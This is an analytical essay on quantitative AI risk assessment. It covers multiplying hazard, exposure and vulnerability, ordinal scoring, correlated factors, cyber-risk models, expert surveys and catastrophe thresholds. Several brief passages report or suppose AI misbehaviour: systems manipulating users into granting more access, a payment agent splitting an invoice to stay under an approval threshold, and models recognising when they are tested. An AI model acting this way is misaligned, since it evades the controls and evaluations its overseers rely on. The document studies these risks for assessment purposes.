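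People can also expand an AI system's own access. Anthropic reports that in 12% of the cases where Claude stopped work in Claude Code, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Most of these requests were presumably legitimate, and a user who wants to finish a job has a reason to agree. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might one day manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access than they should. An agent's access can also grow through a series of honest requests that each seem reasonable. The bank could slow this growth by requiring someone other than the user to approve new access and by giving each new right an expiry date.

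### Access after the assessment

An assessment becomes slightly out of date each time the agent gains a new access right. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risks change. A bank can do part of this automatically by comparing the agent's current rights each night with the ones the assessor approved, so if somebody connected the agent to the payroll database, the bank would know by the next morning.

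Checking which tools an agent has is less useful if the agent can write its own. Stein found signs of help from AI coding agents in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. People still published these servers, so Stein could count them. If agents start building tools whenever they need them, Stein expects monitoring published tools to stop being useful. An assessor would then have to treat permission to run code as access to everything that code could do from the agent's account.

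Nightly comparisons would also miss changes in how people use a system. If the clerks came to trust the chatbot more and checked less of its advice, its effective reach would grow even though its list of permissions stayed empty.

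## Whether hazard, exposure and vulnerability can be multiplied

Several formulas for AI risk multiply their factors, as the flood calculation did. Anyone can multiply three numbers, but the result is the expected harm only if four premises hold:

- The assessor can specify each factor separately from the others.
- Each factor has a scale on which multiplication makes sense, so that doubling the factor doubles the harm.
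- The factors are independent, or the assessor models how they depend on one another.
- A zero in any factor removes the risk.

AI systems put all four premises under strain, though an assessor can repair some of the damage.

### When one factor changes another

Suppose 1% of the payment agent's 20,000 monthly payments contain errors, or 200 a month. The bank installs a better model that makes errors in 0.25% of payments. Encouraged by the lower error rate, the managers let it handle 100,000 payments a month, and the number of payments with errors rises to 250.

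Multiplying the error rate by the number of payments gives the right number of errors both before and after the change. But cutting the error rate by three-quarters cuts the errors by three-quarters only if the number of payments stays the same. Companies give capable agents more work and more access, so a change in the hazard often changes the exposure as well.

Exposure to a persuasive chatbot could grow without any manager deciding to increase it, because people who find the chatbot convincing may use it more and recommend it to friends. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs, which suggests that exposure could grow this way even when the chatbot doesn't benefit its users.

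Floods have this problem too. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) points out that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage. Exposure can grow faster with AI agents, because a bank can connect an agent to another database in an afternoon, while a neighbourhood takes years to build.

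The product can therefore describe the risk of one configuration at one time. To predict the effect of a change, the assessor has to estimate every factor again, including those the change was not meant to affect.

### Multiplying scores

Assessors often have ratings rather than measurements. For example, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated vulnerability to 24 risks from 1 ("not vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). Such a scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks things without fixing the distances between them. A sector rated 4 is more vulnerable than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as vulnerable.

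Multiplying ordinal scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose a bank scores likelihood and exposure from 1 to 5, and each step up covers a range ten times higher. It compares two hazards, each of which would harm everyone exposed:

| | Data leak | Payroll error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 0.2% (score 3) | 0.05% (score 2) |
| People exposed | 2,000 (score 3) | 90,000 (score 4) |
| Product of the scores | 9 | 8 |
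| Expected number of people harmed | 4 | 45 |

The leak gets the higher score, although the payroll error has more than ten times the expected harm. The ranking also depends on how the bank numbers its categories. If it numbered the five categories 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, they would stay in the same order, but the leak would score 9 and the payroll error 10, reversing the bank's priorities without any new information about either hazard.

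*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar reversal under an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. Another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, so the second machine would rank higher on the severity of a single leak, even though it loses less fuel overall.

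*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's framework that gives each hazard a risk score between 1 and 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". Three whole-number scores from 1 to 4 would produce that range. If the framework uses such scores, the scale has only 16 possible values.

Many industries use tables that combine ratings for frequency and severity, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether these tables improve decisions.

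Measuring each factor in real units avoids the problem. For cyber attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI assistance. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeeded and each success cost $50,000, the yearly harm would be $1 million. If AI raised the attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 3%, the yearly harm would be $4.5 million, so AI would have added $3.5 million.

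Even here, nobody can split the whole increase between the factors. The extra attempts alone would add $2 million and the higher success rate alone would add $500,000, but the remaining $1 million arises only because both changed.

### Factors that rise together

Real units do not make factors independent. Let H be the chance of a harmful event in a deployment and X the number of people exposed, and suppose that the event would harm all of them. Both quantities vary between deployments. Their covariance measures whether they tend to be high together:

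Cov(H, X) = E[(H − E[H])(X − E[X])]

Here E means the average. Multiplying out the brackets gives

Cov(H, X) = E[HX] − E[H]E[X] − E[H]E[X] + E[H]E[X] = E[HX] − E[H]E[X],

and therefore

E[HX] = E[H]E[X] + Cov(H, X).

Multiplying the average hazard by the average exposure gives the expected harm only if the covariance between the two is zero. Suppose the hazard H is either 0.01 or 0.09 and the exposure X is either 100 or 900 people, with each value equally likely. The averages are 0.05 and 500, and their product is 25 people.

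| How H and X are related | Calculation | Expected number of people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | (0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 900 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.09 × 900) / 4 | 25 |
| They rise together | (0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 900) / 2 | 41 |
| One rises as the other falls | (0.01 × 900 + 0.09 × 100) / 2 | 9 |

The covariance is 0 in the first row, +16 in the second and −16 in the third. An assessor who measured H in one study and X in another would get the same two averages for all three rows, so could not tell which row applied.

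For AI, the correlation between hazard and exposure could plausibly be negative or positive. If companies keep unproven agents in small trials, the most error-prone agents will reach the fewest people. If they rush powerful but poorly understood agents to all their customers, hazard and exposure will rise together.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulation put the true expected harm at 2.1 times the product of the averages. In it, an attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25%, and made the blast radius 2.5 times as large. Attacks occurred in only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. These invented figures show why an assessor who multiplies averages can miss most of the worst losses.

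Conditional probabilities offer a way to keep the multiplication. The research organisation RAND used them in a 2005 monograph on terrorism, where the formula is

risk = P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | attack that causes damage).

The vertical bar means "given". The factors do not have to be independent, because each is conditional on the ones before it. The last factor includes exposure, since the damage depends on how many people the attack reaches.

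*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses the same identity for technical failures. It multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the expected severity of that harm. Every factor refers to a particular configuration of model, tools, permissions and controls.

The difficulty is then in measuring the probabilities rather than multiplying them. For example, a bank that wants to know the probability of damage *given an attack* can't use its staff's record of catching ordinary typing errors, because an attacker may hide the evidence. It has to test the staff with simulated attacks.

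Without such evidence, the assessor can at least calculate limits. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 2% of the time. If nobody knows how their failures are related, Srivastava recommends using the full range of possibilities, here 0% to 10%. The upper limit would apply if the second safeguard failed every time the first one did, perhaps because both use the same model.

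### What a zero means

A payment agent with no connection to the payroll can't change anyone's salary directly, so multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability correctly gives zero risk for that route. But the agent could still email a clerk a false instruction to change a salary, which is a different route with its own factors.

A zero for one kind of hazard does not rule out other kinds either. Srivastava separates harm that follows a failure from harm caused by a system that works as intended. Suppose the bank's rules require the agent to hold all payments to new suppliers for ten days. The agent follows the rules, and a small clinic runs out of medicine because its new supplier is waiting for the money. Patients suffer even though the probability of a technical failure was zero.

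The assessor also has to distinguish a true zero from a zero in a test. If an agent makes no errors in 299 independent trials that resemble its real work, the assessor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. At 20,000 payments a month, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 200 errors a month. Entering zero in the formula would assume that the agent will never make an error. Srivastava therefore requires assessors to record the remaining risk as an upper bound, or to state that they cannot estimate it.

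Even a true zero might not last if a very capable AI system could persuade someone to give it access.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Terrorism analysts had a long argument about multiplication before AI researchers took up the idea. The US Department of Homeland Security and others used the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence,

in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds and consequence is the resulting damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula could misdirect spending on defence. It leaves out correlations between the factors, its inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and the risks it produces for different targets cannot simply be added. Ranking targets by risk also does not show where money would do most good. RAND made a similar point: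 New York might face a greater risk than Des Moines, but a dollar could still buy more protection in Des Moines.

Cox's most fundamental objection is that the probability of an attack depends partly on what the defender does, because a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may study the defences before choosing a target. Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, likewise treats the threat and the state of the targeted system as interdependent.

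Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks, say on two port cities. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one city, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both less thoroughly, reducing the deaths to 200,000 in either city. The attacker can carry out only one attack and cares only about whether it succeeds.

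A simple analysis predicts attack B, so the defender concentrates on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker commits to B without research | Attacker researches B first |
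|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect both cities | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The two columns have different best defences, even though the initial chances of success are the same in both. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out might protect both cities, because the worst outcome in that row is 144,000 deaths rather than 180,000.

Defenders of the formula objected that such toy examples did not prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads. In their example, concentrating on B is still the best choice if the attacker's research would reveal little.

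The National Research Council took a position between the two. It considered the three factors suitable for breaking down risk and organising information, but not adequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. Analysts could in principle account for dependence between the factors by multiplying conditional probabilities, but this would not show how a choice that affects one factor changes the others. The council recommended exploring models, including game-theoretic ones, in which the probability of an attack changes in response to events. It thought much more highly of the department's models for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, which used extensive data and had been checked against real events.

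Cox's critique also applies to people who misuse AI if they can choose between targets, learn about the defences and switch targets easily. Someone who uses an AI system to look for flaws in 50 banks' software meets all three conditions. AI may strengthen the critique by making the attacker's research easier. If one bank repairs its software, its own risk falls, but the attacker may move to the next bank, and the total risk may hardly change.

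The critique matters less when a fraudster sends the same forged invoice to thousands of companies without studying any of them. The rate of such attacks may be steady enough to estimate from last month's figures, at least until the fraudster notices that the invoices have stopped working.

An AI system can itself respond to defences if it pursues an objective, can discover which actions people block and has other ways to reach its goal. For example, if the bank lowered its approval threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, the agent that split a disputed invoice into payments of less than $10,000 could make smaller payments. It could do this without being malicious or having read the bank's risk assessment. A model that merely misreads a 7 as a 1 would make the same mistake whatever the threshold, so it is reasonable to assume a fixed error rate for that model.

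Unlike terrorism analysts, developers can run copies of an AI system against different safeguards and watch how it responds. This helps only if the system behaves the same way outside the test, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that a system might recognise that it is being evaluated.

Instead of the formula, Cox recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. For AI, this would require knowing what the system is trying to achieve. The bank knows which objective it gave its invoice agent, but people who worry about a misaligned superintelligence do so because they might not know its goals.

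### A checklist or a calculation

Hendrycks and Mazeika can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that their multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". If the formula isn't meant to calculate anything, it can't give a wrong number, but it can still remind people to look for several kinds of measures. The AI Safety Book's online lesson *Risk Decomposition* uses it this way in an exercise about icy roads. People can see that a town relying only on seatbelts could also grit its roads without calculating the risk.

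The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing booklet for policymakers, uses the terrorism factors in a similar way. It calls threat, vulnerability and consequence a "common heuristic" and describes risk as a function of the three, but doesn't multiply them. In its example of cyber attacks, AI makes malicious people more capable (threat), complex computer systems and gullible staff give them a way in (vulnerability), and the damage can spread to other infrastructure (consequence).

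The booklet's recommendations are meant to reduce different factors. Restricting access to the most capable models would mainly lower the threat, while crisis planning and backup systems would limit the consequences. Better testing would reduce uncertainty about all three factors. Cox's critique does not refute this use of the factors, because the booklet neither calculates risk nor ranks targets by it.

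But the choice of factors can still mislead. The booklet defines threat as "who acts and why", which suits a cyber attack better than an accident. If an agent pays the wrong supplier because two companies have similar names, there is no hostile actor to describe. A reader who started with threats could overlook the problem, although the booklet includes technical failures under vulnerability. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability make a better checklist when accidents matter as much as attacks.

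A checklist and a calculation therefore need different things:

| | Checklist | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Question it can answer | Have we overlooked a kind of measure? | How much harm should we expect, and how much would a measure prevent? |
| Separate factors | Distinct enough to suggest different measures | Defined so that nothing counts twice |
| Scale | None | Probabilities, numbers of people, money or other real units |
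| Dependence | Worth discussing | Included through conditional probabilities or a model of responses |
| A zero | A reason to look for other routes | Valid only for the route it describes |

Problems usually arise when someone puts numbers into a checklist of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to doing this when they suggest weighting the risks from different hazards by their probabilities to get an expected risk. That would require each risk to be a quantity, but a notional product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability is not one.

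*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes that risk equations include how well an AI system, its human operators and their organisation work together. It represents this with a number above 0 and up to 2, where values below 1 reduce risk and values above 1 amplify it. The paper places this number in front of Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences, but also says that "×" indicates interaction. A value of 1.5 could therefore mean that accidents are 50% more likely, 50% worse, or only that the organisation should train its operators. The idea is a useful addition to a checklist, but the equation is not precise enough to justify a numerical value.

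An assessor can often tell which use is justified by writing the units beside the numbers. For the payment agent, the calculation might be

50 unverified payments a month × 6% lost × $20,000 per lost payment = $60,000 a month.

The result is an amount of money, which the bank can compare with the cost of checking new account numbers. If the 6% came from payments to unverified accounts, that figure already reflects the link between the first two factors. A hazard score of 4, an exposure score of 3 and a vulnerability score of 5 also give a product of 60, but that number has no unit. The bank would do better to keep the three scores separate and ask what it could do about each.

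## Estimating the quantities from tests, incidents and expert judgement

The bank could estimate its payment agent's losses at $60,000 a month because it had records of every payment and knew which ones it had lost. Assessors of advanced AI rarely have such records, and they have none for disasters that have never happened. They rely on tests of AI systems, reports of past incidents and expert judgement, each of which leaves out something the calculation needs.

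### What each kind of evidence can show

A capability test shows that an AI system can do something under the conditions of the test, but it doesn't measure how often the system will face those conditions in use. Suppose testers send the payment agent 200 forged invoices and it pays 40 of them, or 20%. At that rate, the agent will pay about one forged invoice a month if criminals send the bank 5, and about 100 if they send 500.

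| Evidence | About the hazard | About exposure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The agent pays 20% of forged invoices | Which accounts it can reach, if the test copies its real permissions | How many forged invoices arrive |
| Incident reports | Agents at 30 banks have paid forged invoices | Which customers lost money | Unreported cases, payments that went well, and AI's part in the loss |
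| Expert judgement | How many more criminals would try if forgery became easier | How many banks will use agents next year | Facts to check the estimates against |

Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested, that developers may tune models to do well on the tests, and that companies report results in formats that prevent comparison.

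Incident reports show that something has happened, but usually not how many times it could have happened. If agents had made a million payments, thirty reported cases would be a rate of about one in 33,000. If they had made 100 million, the rate would be about one in 3.3 million. If banks reported only a tenth of the cases, the true rates would be ten times higher. The total number of attempted cyber attacks is similarly hard to know, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

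It is also hard to establish what AI contributed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated in 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this because the attackers had used its model. A victim's records would show the break-in but not necessarily who or what had planned it. As criminals build AI into their routine work, researchers will also find it harder to observe attacks made without AI, which they need as a baseline for measuring the difference AI makes.

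Experts can fill some of these gaps, but they need test results and incident reports to reason from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on expert judgement for unprecedented risks, noting that the US nuclear regulator uses expert estimates for power plants. However, nuclear engineers also have failure records for individual parts.

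### A cyber risk model from start to finish

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines the three kinds of evidence in six steps. The steps are to choose scenarios, break each one into quantities, estimate what those quantities would be without AI, pick tests that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how the quantities would change as AI improves, and simulate the total. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack.

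In the scenario they document most fully, groups of about ten professional criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They copy a company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The expected yearly harm is the number of groups, times the attempts each group makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. Without AI, this comes to

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

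The researchers calculated the 6.4% by estimating the chance of getting through each stage of an attack, given success at the previous stage, and multiplying these estimates.

The damage consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom. The researchers calculated the ransom figure by assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Two of their sources supported the 30%, but a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% of victims had paid and got their data back. Using 56% would raise the expected ransom to $308,000 and the total damage by about 18%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the model.

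Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against an outside figure. If all criminal groups of this kind earned as much as the modelled ones, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some support to the modelled ransoms, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the modelled damage.

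The researchers then linked AI to these quantities through two public benchmarks. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and assigned one benchmark to each quantity. Some of the matches are poor. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so they used Cybench for the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that better encryption might strengthen the criminals' position.

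They then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate each quantity if criminals had that system. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers and made all the estimates again.

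AI systems can solve hard tasks while failing easier ones. The best BountyBench result the researchers had found by October 2025 came from an OpenAI system that solved the tasks they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113 and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effects of a system quite different from the real one.

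The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of criminal groups than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. When they also ran the model on the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the model's.

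To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies. After 100,000 repetitions, the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario produced these ranges, each of which contains the middle 90% of results:

| | Baseline without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
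|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Total harm each year | $102 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The most likely total with the AI of October 2025 was $103 million, $1 million above the baseline. This difference does not measure how much AI adds, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a distribution with a long tail of very high values. Similarly, the most likely simulated chance of success was 1.6%, well below the baseline, although the average was higher than without AI. Murray and colleagues therefore compare averages instead.

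By that comparison, the AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm appeared to fall in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact.

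The model assumes that criminals can get round an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods. Both assumptions raise the estimate. The estimate is lowered because the model does not account for more criminals being attracted by a higher chance of success, and because it handles rare, extremely costly attacks poorly. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so studying any one of them better would not reduce the total uncertainty much.

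### A network that includes the defenders

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to determine when the risk from an AI system becomes unacceptable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Murray and colleagues also use one, but mainly to multiply probabilities across the stages of one kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues' network represents the wider situation, including what defenders do, and an assessor can revise it as evidence arrives.

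Suppose, for example, that an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can forge convincing invoices. A bank's chance of a serious loss this year is 5% if the model can do this and 1% if it can't. The overall chance of a serious loss is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%.

The model then passes a forgery test. Models with the ability pass 90% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time by luck. The chance that this one has the ability becomes

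(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the chance of a serious loss rises to about 3.6%. If the bank had set its limit at 3%, this result would require it to act. But if models without the ability passed 60% of the time, the chance of a loss would rise only to about 2.6%. The decision therefore depends on how often the test gives a false alarm, which the developer may not have measured.

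The arrows in these networks can't form a loop, so a basic network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. The tables also grow quickly as causes are added. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which an expert would have to guess.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold. Their method suits deciding whether to release a model, because it accounts for defences and new test results. Murray and colleagues' method suits someone who needs an estimate of losses in dollars, such as an insurer.

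### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study to ask experts about AI risks in general rather than particular scenarios. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each severity figure comes from fewer than 272 people.

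The severity scale had five levels, with thresholds for several kinds of harm. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The paper's summary of the scale gives no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

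For the five years to late 2030, experts divided 100% of the probability among the levels. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest severity ratings.

| Risk | No new safety measures (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
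| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition to release AI quickly | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The intervals show how uncertain the average is, not how much the experts disagreed. If 50 experts answered 0% and 50 answered 40%, the average would be 20% with an interval of about 16% to 24%, even though no expert gave an answer close to 20%.

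Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these chances as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. Under independence, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Some of the risks also overlap, since an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows.

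Experts may also take the money threshold to require a more dramatic event than it does. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and AI increases that by just over 4%, the extra losses will exceed $100 billion in five years. One expert might add up those losses and call them catastrophic, while another might have a single disaster in mind. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level.

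The averages reportedly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a loose standard by which forecasts of 2% and 20% would agree.

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and these ratings already include exposure. They rated information, national security and finance the most vulnerable, and accommodation and food services among the least. They considered finance especially vulnerable to fraud, security flaws and failures of AI systems.

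Saeri and colleagues measured how far experts agreed about the vulnerability of groups of people and organisations, such as AI users and developers. They counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Consensus was rarer in the middle of the scale even though the test is easier to pass there, since three of the five answers count as agreement, compared with two at the top.

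Experts agreed less about priorities. When they picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyber attacks, got 26.8%. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%.

### Whether two assessors would choose the same band

Some assessors use broad bands instead of precise numbers. In PRA for AI, the framework whose taxonomy helps assessors search for hazards, the bands span orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe severity bands that run from marginal to globally catastrophic, likelihood bands defined by odds, and a table that combines the two into one of ten levels of risk. The framework's suggested way to estimate likelihood is to multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do.

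When likelihood bands are wide, assessors who disagree slightly will often choose the same band, but not always. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1%, and estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere within a band on a logarithmic scale. Two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of two will then choose different bands about 30% of the time, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3.

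Multiplying estimates can make the disagreement larger. Two assessors might both put the probability that a capability exists at 90%. One puts misuse at 10% and harm at 5%, which gives a combined probability of 0.45%. The other puts them at 30% and 20%, which gives 5.4%. Neither disagreement looks extreme, but the results differ by a factor of 12, so they must fall in different bands.

There appears to be no published study in which several assessors independently applied these bands to the same AI system. The framework's standard scales and rules for classifying cases should help assessors agree, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The closest evidence comes from Murray and colleagues' nine experts, who disagreed widely about quantities even when given the same scenario and baseline. The Delphi study can't show how closely independent assessors would agree, because its experts saw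 one another's answers before giving their final ones.

Such a study would be fairly cheap. Two assessors could each sort 100 pathways into five likelihood bands. Suppose they agree on 60, and each has put 60% of the pathways in the lowest band and 10% in each of the others. They would agree on 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes that part:

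κ = (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 60% agreement would be much weaker than it sounds.

### What counts as catastrophic

Assessors who agree about what would happen can still disagree about how severe it is unless they use the same threshold. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets one. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

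| What happens | SB 53's threshold | Delphi study's scale |
|---|---|---|
| An accident kills 60 people | Catastrophic | Substantial |
| A payment outage costs $1.2 billion | Catastrophic | Severe |
| 1,500 separate ransomware attacks cost $1 million each | Below the threshold, because no single event is large enough | Severe, if an assessor adds them up |

"Catastrophic" therefore means different things in the law and the survey, so the survey's 21.5% is not the probability of a catastrophe under SB 53. The two also equate deaths with money at different rates. The survey puts a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, while SB 53 puts 50 deaths on the same level as $1 billion, or $20 million per death.

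The last row of the table matters for the ransomware model, whose upper estimate of $1.7 billion a year exceeds SB 53's figure. Those losses come from many attacks costing around a million dollars each, so a company that assessed only catastrophic events could leave out the scenario.

SB 53's threshold specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely, because "plausibly" isn't given a probability. American aviation rules specify both, requiring that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' own thresholds for cyber attacks often specify neither. Jackson and colleagues quote several that refer to "material" or "meaningful" uplift (help to an attacker) without defining how much help that is.

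### What the workshop left unresolved

The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how to structure a risk model. Most models assume that their quantities are independent, which is hard to defend when the same improvement in AI could help with every stage of an attack. But a model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Estimating all of those relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

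They also did not settle how much a model should cover. A set of scenarios captures only part of the risk, so its total is probably an underestimate. This matters a great deal to a regulator, though it may not matter to a bank that wants to know which of two safeguards prevents more losses. The regulator could find that the estimate falls below a threshold when the true risk is above it. Adding detail to each scenario does not correct the underestimate, and where data are scarce it can make guesses look like measurements.

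Participants also disagreed about who should make the estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Professional forecasters might replace some of these experts, but perhaps not on highly technical questions. Language models are cheap and fast, but using them means relying on AI systems to assess the dangers of AI systems, and policymakers may not trust the estimates.

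The hardest problem is validation. Modellers can check a flood model against decades of records, but the AI catastrophes they model have not happened. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make a model easier to refute. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something is wrong with it. That is true in principle, but their range for ransomware losses is $9 million to $1.7 billion, so losses could rise tenfold or fall by nine-tenths and still be within it.

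Workshop participants suggested partial checks, such as changing each input to see whether the conclusions change, or building several models on different assumptions. Two models could give estimates of expected harm that differ tenfold, yet both predict that checking new account numbers prevents more harm than training staff does. That might be enough to choose between the two measures. The shared result would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same benchmarks or the same nine experts.
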